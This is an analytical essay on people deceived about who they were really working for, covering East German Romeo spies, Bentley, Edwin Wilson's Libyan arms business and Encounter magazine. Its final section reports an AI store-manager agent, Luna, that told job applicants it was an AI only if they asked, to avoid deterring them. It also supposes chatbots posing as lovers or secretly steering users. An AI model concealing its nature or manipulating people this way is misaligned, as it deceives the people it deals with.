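In 1960 an HVA man met a 19-year-old West German secretary who was learning French in Paris. He told her who he really was, and she stayed with him. At his suggestion she moved to the office in Bonn where the Foreign Ministry deciphered telegrams from its embassies, and she carried documents out to him in her bag. Five years later the ministry posted her to Warsaw. She hardly saw him, began to drink heavily, and confided in a West German journalist who was really an undercover agent. He persuaded her to confess.

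Before telling the authorities everything, she warned her lover, and he escaped to East Berlin. The warning is unusually clear evidence of attachment. She had already given up the sponsor, so neither politics nor pay can explain it, and it could only have harmed her in court. Being away from him also seems to have weakened the sponsor's hold on her, as the attachment hypothesis predicts, although loneliness and drink may have made her careless as well.

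The HVA sent the man to recover on Bulgaria's Black Sea coast, where he met another West German woman. She later described her case anonymously in a film that the West German government showed to its secretaries in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy* reports that she had just separated from her husband and was on holiday with her daughter, who had burst into tears at the table because her father wasn't there. The next day, a man introduced himself on the beach. The CIA calls her "Inge", and its account matches on the Bulgarian holiday, her arrest in 1977 and her sentence of four years and three months.

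The two accounts differ on how Inge found out. In the Los Angeles Times version, she married the man after about a year, and he told her what his job was and persuaded her to collect documents. In the CIA's version, a newspaper exposed him in an article about the first secretary's case, so he had to admit the truth. Inge appreciated his honesty and stayed. He could no longer enter West Germany, so she travelled to East Berlin at weekends. The East Germans paid for her to learn French and stenography, and she got a post in the West German chancellor's office, where she stayed late to copy documents.

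In both versions she knew what he was before she gave him any documents. She had committed no crime he could hold over her, and she could have gone home to Bonn and reported him. She explained that she "wanted just one thing: security and a home for my child". She was working partly for the man and partly for the family life he seemed to offer. The film's makers also wanted to frighten secretaries away from charming strangers, so they had little reason to dwell on any other motive.

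However, her lover had admitted only whom he worked for, not that their marriage was fake. When she asked for a wedding, the HVA staged one, with vows, rings and a register to sign, and she found out it was a hoax only after her arrest. Marta might likewise forgive Paul for lying about the ally if he convinced her that his fondness for her had always been real. A recruit's attachment can survive learning who the sponsor is much more easily if she doesn't also learn that the handler befriended her on orders.

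### Learning too late to choose

In July 1977, a 32-year-old divorcee who worked as a translator at the American Embassy met a man by the Rhine. He said he was a scientist at a research company devoted to world peace, and they were engaged within three months. According to the CIA, she gave him thousands of secret documents at monthly meetings and never asked what he did with them. The relationship lasted 12 years. A Stasi defector betrayed them both in 1991, after East Germany had ceased to exist.

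By then her fiancé's service had no more work for her, so her case can't show whether she would have kept spying, but it does show how strong her attachment was. Her fiancé had died when a train hit his car, and at her trial in 1996 she focused on finding out whether he had really loved her. The judge blamed her "blind adoration" and gave her a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. She seems to have simply trusted him rather than been wilfully blind.

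Leonore Sütterlin's husband, Heinz, worked for the KGB rather than the HVA. Morgan (1967), in *Russian Officer Defects to U.S., Reveals Spy Ring*, reported that he had come to West Germany with the names of three Foreign Ministry secretaries and orders to marry one of them. He married Leonore in 1960. For about five years she took documents home at lunchtime for him to photograph. Police arrested the couple in October 1967, after the KGB officer who ran them defected.

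Leonore Sütterlin learned in custody that her husband had married her on instructions. She killed herself in a Cologne prison on 16 October. The authorities said the news had distressed her. A magazine article that the CIA filed with Morgan's reports described her as outwardly calm after she heard it, joking with the guards and asking about prison routine. She had also just lost her freedom and her career, and press reports can't establish why she died. They also don't make clear whether she already knew that the papers went to Moscow. By the time she learned the truth about her marriage, she no longer had any choice about the work.

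### When the lover disappeared

According to the CIA, women who spied for love typically refused a replacement Romeo and stopped spying when the affair ended. Women who had come to enjoy espionage would often accept one. The attachment hypothesis predicts this difference, but the CIA gives no numbers. The evidence would also be circular if observers decided that a woman had spied for love because she turned down the replacement.

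An article from *The Times* of London, carried by the NZ Herald, covers the research of Gunnar Take, a historian who found an internal HVA study of its early Romeos. One of them, Herbert Söhler, a well-off estate agent, began courting Margarete Breitbach, a secretary in the chancellor's office, in 1956. In 1959 he was ill and about to return east, so he told her, in a rented flat in the Swiss Alps, that he was an agent of the Red Army. This was also a false flag, since he worked for the Stasi.

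Söhler warned Breitbach that her employers would never believe she hadn't known. She reportedly told him that she still loved him. Three days later he asked her for a letter declaring her love and for secret papers, which he said would persuade Moscow that she wouldn't give him up. She agreed, and he handed her over to another Stasi officer and disappeared. She supplied minor material for a few months, then left the chancellery and married a former boyfriend.

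Fear may have helped to win her agreement, but it doesn't easily explain why she stopped. Her employers would have been just as angry after Söhler left, and by then she had knowingly given away secrets. The main change was his absence, so attachment explains her stopping well, though the new husband may also have played a part. The scene in the Alps probably comes from the HVA's own records, and its training college presented Söhler's work as a masterpiece, so his colleagues had good reason to make her devotion sound complete.

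Another chancellery secretary, codenamed "Schneider", fits the prediction less well. Zwie-Gespräch (1994), a German periodical about the Stasi's past, summarised an HVA study of her case. The HVA withdrew her first lover, "Renner", and gave her a new handler, "Mirbach", who did not suit her. It then replaced Mirbach with "Schade", whose task was to restore a "personal relationship". He succeeded, and she was a reliable source for a long time.

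Then Schade's identity card disappeared from its hiding place, and West German newspapers printed his picture as a wanted man. Schneider became frightened, stopped answering the HVA and tried to resign from the chancellery. The chancellery knew nothing of this and refused her resignation. The HVA sent yet another man to win her back. She had decided to stop, but she offered her sister, whom Schade had recruited years earlier, as a replacement. The sister took over her job but soon quit as well, which the HVA blamed on Schneider's "negative influence".

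The HVA officers blamed the removal of Renner, in whom she had seen the fulfilment of her wishes as a woman, for her quitting. This is a strange conclusion, because she had worked well for Schade long after Renner left. The wanted picture is a much simpler explanation for why she quit when she did. Her story suggests that a service can sometimes replace a recruit's lover with another, but that a bad enough scare will still make the recruit quit.

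Recruits may also refuse a recruiter's request while they are still attached to him. Erna Knaupmeier, a telephonist in the same office, had a relationship for years with a Romeo, Albert Weissbach, whom her son came to see as a second father. When the HVA recalled Weissbach in 1962, he begged her to join him in East Germany without telling her why he had to go. She refused, though she was evidently devoted to him. For months she paid the rent on his flat and sent him parcels and love letters. She also reported his disappearance to her superiors. It isn't clear that she ever learned the truth.

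### Gabriele Gast

Gabriele Gast served the HVA for 21 years, 17 of them inside the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. She was a West German doctoral student when she met a man in East Germany posing as a mechanic. Müller-Enbergs and Friis call him Karl-Heinz and date her recruitment to 1968. After they spent a summer together, he told her who he was. She went home, returned every three months to train and to see him, and became engaged to him. She joined the BND in 1973 and rose to a senior post.

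Gast therefore learned the truth before she had much to betray. The HVA had no long record of crimes to use against her, she had no wasted years to justify, and she knew whom she was serving when she joined the BND. Fear of prosecution could have made it harder for her to confess later, but it can't explain why she started spying. Her case is weaker evidence about deceived recruits in general, because she had been deceived only about a boyfriend and had not yet spent years working for the wrong side.

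The CIA concludes that Gast was in love with the excitement of espionage rather than with Karl-Heinz. Müller-Enbergs and Friis think her independent political views outlasted her emotional tie to him. Gast also gave political reasons. In a 1995 speech, she mocked the label "Romeo victim" and said that solidarity with East Germany and its people had governed what she and agents like her had done for decades. Eichner (2015), a former Stasi colonel who admires her, prints the speech in full in *Agentin in der BND-Zentrale*.

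Gast was speaking against a bill meant to spare former East German spies from punishment, objecting that to ask for immunity was to admit to a crime. She had already served her prison sentence, so she had little to gain from the bill and an obvious reason to insist that her cause was a good one. Even so, somebody who had spied mainly for fun or for a man would have had little reason to attack the bill on principle.

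A decision she made in 1980 is better evidence. She had adopted a disabled son, and she had to decide whether to keep risking an arrest that would leave him without her. NATO had recently decided to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering arms talks, and she believed world peace was at stake. She carried on. This account comes from her memoirs, so she might have tidied up her reasons. But she had a strong personal reason to stop, and excitement seems a poor explanation for ignoring it. In 1986, according to Eichner, she joined East Germany's ruling party, which an agent in her position could do only in secret and which did nothing for her career in the BND.

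Attachment still played some part, though perhaps no longer attachment to Karl-Heinz. When Werner Großmann succeeded Wolf as head of the HVA, he asked to meet her and she declined. He supposed that a newcomer would disturb her close ties to Wolf and, even more, to the officers who ran her, but he admitted that he didn't know her actual reasons. She may have cared a good deal about whom she dealt with, but she kept working after Wolf had gone, and Großmann said that her work never suffered.

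Her love for Karl-Heinz may also have come before her politics. The HVA's manual recommended this sequence, in which a recruit becomes attached first to the man and then to the cause. If Karl-Heinz drew her towards communism, her attachment to him explains how she acquired the conviction that later kept her working without him. A service that achieves this shift no longer depends on one handler to keep the recruit working.

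### Elizabeth Bentley after Golos

The American Elizabeth Bentley also spied for a lover, whom she lost when he died, with no police alarm involved. She joined the American Communist Party in March 1935 and volunteered to spy on the Italian fascist propaganda library in New York where she worked. In 1938 the party put her in touch with Jacob Golos, and they soon became lovers. At this point she believed she was working only for the American party.

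Bentley later testified that it took her more than a year to learn Golos's real name and about two years to learn that he worked for Soviet intelligence, which puts that discovery in about 1940. She had a reason to date it late, since she presented herself in public as a naive woman whom Golos had seduced into espionage. She is unlikely to have found out much later than 1940, though. That year the Justice Department made Golos register as an agent of the Soviet government, and he began handing his American sources over to her because he had become too conspicuous.

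Bentley's discovery was easier to accept than Marta's would be, because a loyal communist could see the Soviet Union as the head of her own movement. But Bentley had become a spy to fight fascism, and in 1940 Stalin had a pact with Hitler. She carried on, and was soon collecting documents from a large network of officials in Washington. Love for Golos would explain this, but so would party loyalty, since the communists who remained in the party had to accept the pact too.

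When Golos died of a heart attack in November 1943, Bentley took his place. If she had been working only for him, she should have stopped. Besides her own word, there is evidence that she continued in a Soviet cable that American codebreakers later read. Her new Soviet contact, Iskhak Akhmerov, sent it to Moscow in April 1944 and reported on her meeting with a second group of sources that she had recently taken on.

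Her break with the Soviets followed a series of quarrels. Akhmerov wanted her sources to report directly to him, and she ignored his orders for months with the support of Earl Browder, the head of the American party. In June 1944 Browder agreed to Akhmerov's demand for her most important network. Later that year the Soviets told her to hand over her remaining sources and to give up her position at the shipping company that served as their front, where she eventually earned $800 a month. She was lonely and drinking heavily. In August 1945 she went to the FBI office in New Haven but revealed very little.

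She committed herself to confessing only in November. By then she had told her Soviet controller that he and his colleagues were gangsters, and she feared they might kill her. A former communist editor who knew she was a spy had also turned against the party. Fear of the Soviets, and of exposure by someone else, explains the date of her confession much better than Golos's death two years earlier.

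Bentley said that she had turned against communism when Browder gave in, because she saw that he was a puppet of Moscow. This is hard to reconcile with her testimony that she had known about Soviet intelligence since about 1940, though she might have believed until 1944 that the American party still had some say in the work. Her biographers doubt that her objections were ideological. They point to her lifelong dislike of taking orders and her loss of a role that had made her important.

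The loss of her role fits the sequence of events well, since she kept working while she had sources to run and approached the FBI after the Soviets had taken them away. But Golos had given her that role, and while he lived he had helped keep Soviet officers away from her sources. When he died, she lost his protection as well as his company. If Akhmerov had let her go on running the network in Golos's way, she might well have kept working for the Soviets, however much she missed him.

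## Quitting and confessing

Elizabeth Bentley confessed about three months after her first visit to the FBI. A recruit who wants to get out can do so in several ways, but each requires something that not every recruit has.

If Marta stops answering Paul, she must be able to manage without his money. If she wants to report him, she needs somebody who will believe her and keep her name from him. If she wants immunity first, she needs an offer she can trust and information the prosecutors don't already have. Jerry Whitworth's letters to the FBI led to no agreement because neither side would trust the other first. Open resignation would be an odd choice for Marta, since nobody knows she works for Paul. It suits people the public already connects with the work, such as magazine editors, who can protect their reputations by resigning publicly.

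### Work that seemed to come from the CIA

In 1976 two former CIA men, Edwin Wilson and Frank Terpil, went into business with Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya. They sold him explosives and timers, set up a laboratory to make disguised bombs, and hired American ex-soldiers to train his men. Many of the people they hired believed, or later said they had believed, that the CIA had approved the work. *The Qaddafi Connection* (Hersh, 1981) is the first part of a two-part magazine article on the business by the reporter Seymour Hersh. The second part survives in the CIA's files with a memo by Fitzwater (1981), an agency administrator.

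Wilson rarely needed to say outright that he spoke for the CIA. On Friday nights he took employees drinking in the Virginia bars where off-duty CIA officials went. He took a serving CIA officer, Patry Loomis, to a sales meeting. One employee told Hersh that Wilson would suggest he was still under deep cover. Because this false flag relied mostly on hints, a suspicious recruit had very little to check.

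Sources disagree about how false the claim of CIA backing was. The CIA repeatedly denied authorising the Libyan work. Joel Lisker, a Senate lawyer quoted in Time's *Trafficking in Terror for Libya*, suspected that the agency probably knew about it, because it badly wanted somebody close to Gaddafi. But even if some officials knew and kept quiet, Gaddafi was the sponsor, because he paid for the work and got the bombs.

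### Kevin Mulcahy and the missile

Kevin Mulcahy had worked for the CIA in the 1960s, and his father had spent 28 years there. He was counselling addicts in Virginia when Wilson offered him at least $50,000 a year to join the export business. If he stayed for a year, Wilson would also let him use a nine-bedroom farmhouse as a home for troubled teenagers.

Mulcahy took care to check on his partners. Within days of joining Wilson and Terpil as a partner in a new company, he found orders for machine guns and silencers bound for Zambia. He telephoned the FBI and showed the orders to the federal firearms bureau. Officials told him the sale was legal and they had nothing against his partners. He reasoned that if the authorities let these men sell silencers, the CIA must be behind them. Wilson then took him to the home of Theodore Shackley, one of the most powerful officials in the agency's clandestine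 service, and the friendly conversation convinced him. When Gaddafi ordered hundreds of thousands of timers, Wilson and Terpil told Mulcahy they were for clearing mines left over from the 1973 war.

Mulcahy also liked the explanation that the CIA was involved. Hersh writes more than once that he believed it "or wanted to believe" it, and Mulcahy admitted taking part in questionable deals, including a sale of embargoed ammunition to South Africa. But he had asked a real question and received a reassuring answer, so he wasn't wilfully blind, at least at first.

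In late August 1976, while Mulcahy was travelling in Europe, his partners told him to buy a Redeye, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, for Libya. In Copenhagen he discussed it with a foreign military attaché he knew, who said that Libya could want a single Redeye only for a terrorist attack. Mulcahy walked the streets until sunrise and then flew home. In the company's files he found contracts for a 26-week course in espionage and sabotage, along with forgeries of his own signature. As the company's president, he could be held criminally responsible, and he said his partners "had set me up beautifully".

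Mulcahy rang the CIA's duty officer shortly before midnight on a Sunday in September, and Shackley called him back. Mulcahy asked whether this was a CIA operation. Shackley was noncommittal, which Mulcahy took to mean no. This was a shaky inference, because an official protecting a real secret operation might have answered the same way. But while waiting for the call, Mulcahy had telephoned an old family friend in the CIA's Office of Security, who found the papers worrying and suggested he go to the FBI. He went, feeling that he was betraying former colleagues.

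A secretary at the company told Mulcahy that Wilson was going to kill him. He spent three weeks camping with a rifle, moving every evening, and then took a false name and a job as an addiction counsellor in a small town. His previous career let him earn a living without Wilson, which made it easier to disappear.

Mulcahy expected quick arrests. Instead, Shackley wrote a memorandum that described him as irrational, paranoid and alcoholic, and in December 1977 a Justice Department office concluded that Wilson and Terpil had broken no American law. Mulcahy testified to a grand jury without asking for immunity. Officials told Hersh that Mulcahy's evidence became the core of the indictments, which came only in April 1980. By then Wilson had shipped some 40,000 pounds of plastic explosive to Libya. Mulcahy said that if he had to do it again, he would take his documents to the White House or a journalist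 and never to a government agency.

Hersh's account relies heavily on Mulcahy, but it is fairly well supported. Federal authorities accepted Mulcahy's story, and investigators later matched a handwritten list of explosives in his papers to a real shipment.

### Three men hired to kill somebody else

In 1976 Wilson also recruited three Cubans who had worked for the CIA to kill someone for Gaddafi. Hersh doesn't name them, but Spartacus Educational's *Edwin P. Wilson* identifies them as Rafael Quintero and two brothers he chose, Rafael and Raoul Villaverde. They later told the CIA that they had at first believed the target was Carlos "the Jackal", an internationally wanted terrorist. Wilson paid them about $30,000 for expenses. After meeting him in Geneva, they learned the target was Umar Muhayshi, a Libyan defector who had plotted to overthrow Gaddafi. They refused, went home and reported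 the offer to the CIA.

Wilson had wanted a murder from the beginning, so the job had not become any bigger. But the American government might plausibly want Carlos dead, whereas killing Muhayshi would obviously help Gaddafi, so the men learned who the sponsor was when they learned the target's name. Unlike Mulcahy, they had accepted an extreme task and gave it up when they found out whom it was for.

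Leaving was also easy for them. They had taken some expense money and flown to Europe, but they had killed nobody, and they knew people at the CIA whom they could tell. Their case can't show which of these things mattered most.

The refusal itself is in some doubt. Spartacus Educational says only that the contract "was later cancelled", so Wilson or the Libyans may have called it off before the Cubans turned it down. Hersh's version is better evidence because he wrote it within five years and it describes what the CIA passed to federal investigators. But the information originally came from three men who had to explain why they had taken money for a murder.

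### Luke Thompson asks for permission

Luke Thompson was a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, the Green Berets. Philip Taubman told his story in a magazine article that the CIA kept with its *Staff Meeting Minutes of 6 July 1982*. Loomis phoned Thompson in July 1977 and offered well-paid work abroad for a team of former Green Berets. Thompson worried that a foreign intelligence service might be setting a trap, so he called military intelligence at Fort Bragg, his base in North Carolina. He says that two officers came to his house to discuss the offer, and that he later heard they had checked it "to the top" and found it legal.

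Thompson's commanders gave him leave, and he recruited three others. The men say that Wilson's people promised them $6,500 a month and that they believed they were infiltrating Libyan intelligence for their own government. They had some reason to believe this. Thompson had spent years on secret missions, some of them assassinations, and his commanding officer told Taubman that the Libyan job was no more bizarre than many the CIA had approved. Others believed it too. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA tied to Green Berets in anti-Qaddafi training* reports that one serving sergeant and nine former Green Berets thought they were on a CIA-approved mission.

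At a palace outside Tripoli, the Libyans showed the men a laboratory where Americans were teaching Libyans to make terrorist bombs. Thompson says this troubled him, but he went on training Libyan commandos for several weeks before deciding that he couldn't work for a terrorist organisation. He then said he had to go home for personal reasons, and his employers gave him a ticket. The excuse was prudent, because in Zurich Wilson had told the men that he would kill anyone who double-crossed him. Once he was safely back at Fort Bragg, Thompson reported what he had seen.

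Thompson's claim that he checked with military intelligence is the weakest part of his story. The Christian Science Monitor's *The strange case of Sergeant Thompson* treats the check as fact, but Taubman could not confirm it. Thompson couldn't remember the names of the two officers. Two other intelligence officers at the base gave contradictory accounts, and his commanding officer said the army had approved the leave because it thought he was looking into a civilian job. Taubman allows that Thompson may have invented the approval to justify himself. If he did, he went to Libya with much less reason to trust Loomis. But a senior intelligence officer, Carl Oelschig, confirmed that Thompson reported to him after returning, and said he almost fell out of his chair.

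Thompson testified despite threatening phone calls in the middle of the night. Prosecutors did not indict him, but his military career was over. He retired in 1978, worked on oil rigs for three years and then began training as a nurse.

### Harper, Brower and the men from China Lake

John Harper, a former CIA bomb technician, had helped build the laboratory in Tripoli and make bombs disguised as ashtrays and tea kettles. He came home in October 1976, learned that Mulcahy had gone to the authorities, and went to the CIA himself. He may have been waiting for someone else to speak first. He also had reason to protect himself, since Mulcahy knew who worked in Tripoli and Harper would look much better as a witness than a suspect.

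Two civilian employees of the US Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, in California, spent their annual leave at Wilson's camp in 1977, then returned to their government jobs and told nobody. Hersh does not report what they thought they were doing there. They could stop when their leave ran out and had salaries to go back to, so staying silent did them no harm until investigators found them.

Jerome Brower, the California manufacturer who supplied the explosives, carried on for much longer and also recruited some of the bomb experts. Nothing in Hersh's article suggests that he ever believed the CIA had approved. Mulcahy heard that Brower and his company had made $1 million from the largest shipment alone. Brower twice denied to a grand jury that he had attended the meeting where the partners planned the first shipment. After investigators confronted him with his own handwritten list of the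 explosives, he agreed to cooperate if prosecutors dropped all but one of the charges. They could make him a credible offer because they already had the proof, whereas Whitworth had wanted a deal before the FBI knew his name.

### The editors of *Encounter*

The secret at *Encounter*, a London monthly on politics and culture, was much milder. The CIA funded the magazine from its founding in 1953, through the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist organisation based in Paris. By 1966 its editors were Melvin Lasky, an American who ran the political side, and Frank Kermode, an English literary critic. The poet Stephen Spender, a founding editor, was editor-at-large. All three had signed up for a magazine that opposed communism, so none of them had been serving an enemy.

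Lasky knew the most. Prospect's *The mystery behind “Encounter” magazine* (2022) reports that he admitted to Kermode in April 1967 that he had known since 1963, when he heard it from Michael Josselson, the CIA officer who ran the Congress. He said he had kept quiet to "protect" his colleagues. Yet he had joined Spender and a former editor in a letter to the New York Times, *Freedom of Encounter Magazine* (Spender, Lasky and Kristol, 1966), that denied knowledge of any "indirect" benefactions. By his own account, Lasky therefore stayed on for about four years after finding out and helped to deceive the public. Only his word supports the 1963 date, but he had no reason to claim he had known earlier than he did.

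Spender maintained that he had not known about the CIA's role. Kermode (1995) offers some support for this, recalling that in the summer of 1966 he heard Spender on the telephone, angrily demanding the truth from the head of a foundation that supported the Congress. According to the Prospect article, the CIA's role probably was news to Spender, but it is less certain that he was unaware that the British Foreign Office had been paying his salary.

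Kermode admits in his memoir that when he joined the magazine in 1965 he had heard the rumours about its past funding, had made only an "imperfect investigation" of them, and knew somewhere in his mind that he "was being set up". He couldn't find out the magazine's circulation or much about its finances. He later thought he should have left, but at the time he asked for more control.

In 1966 the writer Conor Cruise O'Brien accused *Encounter* of serving the CIA's purposes. The magazine attacked him in print and he sued for libel. Over lunch, Kermode asked Josselson about the accusations. Josselson denied them and said he would no more lie to Kermode than to his own son. Kermode's doubts were growing, but he decided that if he stayed he "must behave as if I fully accepted those assurances", and he defended the case. He had put the question to the man who knew the answer, so it would be unfair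 to call this wilful blindness, but he accepted the answer because otherwise he would have had to leave.

### What exposure changed

In February and March 1967, after the student association's secret came out, American journalists published credible accounts of the CIA's support for *Encounter*. Kermode disliked learning for certain that he was "as I had suspected, a dupe". Probably more important, the reports made it riskier for him to stay, because he and Spender had been repeating Josselson's and Lasky's denials to other people. Everybody could now see that the denials were false, and the two men might look like liars. *Prospect* argues that this bothered them more than the CIA's money did.

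By 20 March Kermode knew that Lasky had admitted the connection, but instead of resigning, he and Spender decided that Lasky should leave and that they should run the magazine. The trustees met in April without settling anything. Kermode handed in his own resignation and Spender's only after the magazine's proprietor, the newspaper owner Cecil King, backed Lasky on 5 May. Spender told the *New York Times* that any editor "knowingly or unknowingly involved" in receiving such funds ought to resign. *Prospect* attributes the resignations to a failed attempt to take power.

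This is a little harsh. Kermode says openly in his memoir that he and Spender hoped to run the magazine honestly, and meant to resign and start a rival if they couldn't. Spender explained in Partisan Review's *For the Record* (1972) that he had thought all the editors should resign so that the trustees could decide freely. He said he and Kermode left because they would no longer work with Lasky. They may have wanted power and also objected to a liar. But they were ready to stay without Lasky, which shows that the CIA's past role was not enough to make them leave.

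By then Kermode and Spender also had no regular CIA payment to refuse. King's company had taken over the magazine in 1963 or 1964, and the Congress's president told NZPA-Reuter that CIA money had stopped reaching the Congress in January 1966. Kermode suspected that the agency still had some indirect influence, but he told King he had no complaint about the current funding. So when he and Spender resigned after the discovery, they were breaking with Lasky more than with the CIA. Their resignations don't show that either man would have quit if Josselson had told him the truth in private, as he told Lasky.

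Recruits with another income could more easily afford to quit. Kermode had a university job and spent only a day or two a week at *Encounter*. After the meeting with King, a well-connected lawyer warned him that King could stop him ever working in London again, but Kermode was confident that King's power didn't extend to universities. His friend John Wain, a freelance writer, needed the magazine's fees and approved of its politics. After a very long walk, Wain gave up his contract out of loyalty to Kermode, but he was writing for the magazine again a few years later.

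Other contributors saw no reason to resign. The politician Roy Jenkins said that everyone had known about the heavy American subsidies, and he didn't think it was worse for the money to come from a government agency than from the gin distiller he had vaguely assumed was paying.

Public claims of ignorance are hard to take at face value here. In April 1967 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin advised Lasky that the magazine's proper role was "to say that they acted as they did in ignorance", according to Powerbase's *Political Warfare Timeline 1967*. This may have been true of Spender, but it was false of Lasky. Lasky kept his job after the exposure because King valued him as an editor and by then already knew the worst. He lost a third English colleague, Nigel Dennis, two years after the others, but stayed until the magazine closed in 1991.

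### When recruits leave

The Libyan and *Encounter* cases suggest several conditions that make leaving more likely, and there are exceptions to all of them.

Recruits who have done little so far find it easier to quit and come forward, because they have less to confess. The Cubans left before they had hurt anybody, and Mulcahy had been in the business for only about six months. But Harper left after making bombs, and Whitworth resigned after nine years of stealing codes. Some of the secretaries courted by East German agents learned the truth before handing over any documents and still went ahead.

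Recruits who regard their sponsor as an enemy have a strong reason to quit, as the Cubans did. Some recruits quit without that reason. Philip Sherburne, for example, pulled the student association away from an agency of his own elected government. Having an enemy as a sponsor doesn't always make recruits quit either, since many in Israel allegedly kept working after they realised that they were serving Iran.

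Mulcahy is the best example of a recruit who left after the sponsor suddenly asked for much more. He had put up with silencers and timers, but not a missile that could destroy an airliner. The size of the request may not have been his reason for leaving, though. He could reconcile timers for mine clearance with his belief that he was working for the CIA, but not the missile, so he also learned something about the sponsor from the request. The Cubans left after getting new information, even though the request hadn't grown. Recruits can also refuse a large task and keep doing small ones, as several of the people hired online did. A handler can avoid both problems by raising his demands slowly.

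Having somebody to talk to seems to help. Mulcahy had the attaché and the family friend, and Kermode and Spender had each other. But Thompson apparently made his decision alone in Libya, and five years later he told Taubman, "You're the first person I've confided in." A confidant may also stay on after learning the truth, as Michael Wood did for six months after Sherburne told him about the CIA.

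Of the conditions that might help a recruit quit, an authority that listens has the most awkward evidence. Mulcahy went to the authorities about the silencers and they reassured him, so he stayed. If Thompson is telling the truth, military intelligence reassured him as well, and he flew to Libya. Both men had done what a cautious person should do, and it made the false flag more convincing. When Mulcahy later wanted to leave, the CIA and the FBI did not listen well, but he left anyway. A receptive authority may matter less to whether a recruit quits than to whether his quitting stops the operation, since Wilson's shipments went on for years after the first reports.

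### Charney's safe way out

David Charney, an American psychiatrist who has spent many hours interviewing captured spies, thinks many of them would have stopped earlier if they had had somewhere to go. He proposes a new government body to receive them, the National Office of Intelligence Reconciliation (NOIR). According to American Thinker's *New Deal for Insider Spies Could Have Prevented Snowden Case* (2014), spies who turned themselves in would face punishments other than prison in exchange for full cooperation. Those who broke the agreement would go straight to jail. Charney thinks finding out which secrets a spy has given away is far more important than punishing him.

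The proposal would change the incentives that kept Marta working for Paul, just as the prosecutors' offer of three years did by making confession her best choice. Fox News' *The Foxhole* describes the office as a "well-advertised safe harbor". The advertising matters because a spy who could read the terms beforehand would not have to bargain anonymously through a newspaper, as Whitworth did.

*Benefits of the NOIR Concept*, published by Charney's organisation, NOIR4USA, adds that reconciled spies could feed false information to their old handlers. It also quotes an unnamed former CIA counterintelligence officer, who says that unhappy spies keep going "because they realize there's no way out". This fits Whitworth's letters well, but it is an endorsement that the organisation chose to publish, and it doesn't show how many spies feel this way. Another reader quoted in the paper liked the proposal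 but called it "a difficult sell".

The obvious objection is that the scheme rewards treason, because someone who has sold secrets for years would escape the prison sentence that a less calculating spy receives. NOIR4USA's *Rationales for the NOIR Concept* replies that the organisation would like even harsher treatment for spies who are caught in the usual way. Harsher punishment would make the office more attractive to spies who have not been caught. The paper compares the policy to sheepdogs, which frighten sheep from every direction except the pen.

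This answer works well for people who are already spying, but less well for people who are thinking of starting. Suppose Marta has saved money from Paul that is worth two years of freedom to her, and the office lets her keep it. If reconciliation takes away the equivalent of three years of freedom, she ends up a year worse off than if she had never met him, but if it takes away only one, she ends up a year better off. Longer sentences for captured spies won't deter her if she is confident of confessing before anyone catches her. To deter people from starting, the office would therefore have to take away more than the spy had gained, but not so much that nobody came forward.

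The objection that forgiving spies encourages spying is weakest for deceived recruits, because people don't plan to be tricked into serving an enemy. An offer to forgive only them would encourage very little new spying, but it would encourage many spies to claim they had been deceived, as Orlin Roussev did after his arrest in Britain.

A reconciliation office that offers generous terms also needs to be discreet, because a spy would not call it if he feared that his handlers would soon find out. Mulcahy went into hiding because he was sure that word of his call to the CIA would reach Wilson within days.

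## What people do when the employer or adviser turns out to be an AI

The recruits described so far discovered sponsors run by people, such as the CIA, Iranian intelligence or Gaddafi's government. AI systems have now begun to hire staff, post errands and advise people on their private affairs, and some of the people involved did not know at first what they were dealing with. Marta, for instance, might make any of these discoveries:

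- The partner is an AI. The Paul who writes to her is a chatbot that the rival state runs.
- An AI gives the orders. Paul is a real man, but software decides what he asks Marta for and how much he pays.
- An adviser has a hidden aim. Marta always knew she was asking a chatbot about her debts, and now learns that somebody instructed it to steer her towards selling secrets.

Each discovery can happen without the others, and in every case Marta is still working for the rival state. She may mind one much more than another. A clerk who would happily take orders from software could be furious to learn that it had been steering her, so evidence about how people react to one discovery is weak evidence about how they react to the others.

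### Luna's job interviews

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that looks for ways AI agents fail, announced that it had put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as email and a bank card. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* adds that Luna chose the concept, set the prices, hired the staff and commissioned a muralist. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying that Luna hired staff because she "knew that she needed them".

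Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by telephone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. Its stated reason was that saying so in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". KGB officers hid Moscow's role for much the same reason. But Luna's approach was much milder than a false flag, because it didn't invent a human employer and applicants could apparently learn the truth by asking.

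Nobody could have worked in the shop for long without finding out that their employer was an AI, because customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone and Luna sets the staff's hours. Applicants therefore learned during the interview, between the offer and the first day, or very soon after they started, and by then they had put almost nothing into the job.

Moneywise reports that Luna kept the camera off in interviews, and that Felix Johnson, one of the two people it hired to staff the store, said he was wary because of AI scams. This suggests that he had guessed or learned something about Luna before he accepted the job. He seems to have worried about being cheated, not about having an AI boss, and a real shop that paid a real wage would have settled that worry.

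The AI may also have attracted people. Some computer science students applied out of curiosity, presumably because they had worked out who was behind the listing, and Luna rejected them for lacking retail experience. The Next Web doesn't say how many applicants asked about the AI and mentions no one who withdrew after hearing the answer, so Luna's prediction that the truth would drive away good applicants is untested. The article also doesn't say what Luna told the muralist, who could have finished a contract by email without learning anything about the client.

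### Who paid the wages

The staff took their orders from Luna, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company added the qualifier "For now" to its statement that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

Luna was therefore the handler, and the sponsor was a human company. Johnson and his colleague learned that an AI had interviewed them and was giving them orders, but they were still working for the benefit of Andon Labs, which had put up the money and wanted to see how Luna behaved. The two men also had very little to lose by staying. Marta has to wonder whether Paul will betray her or stop paying, but Andon Labs had settled both questions for its staff before they began.

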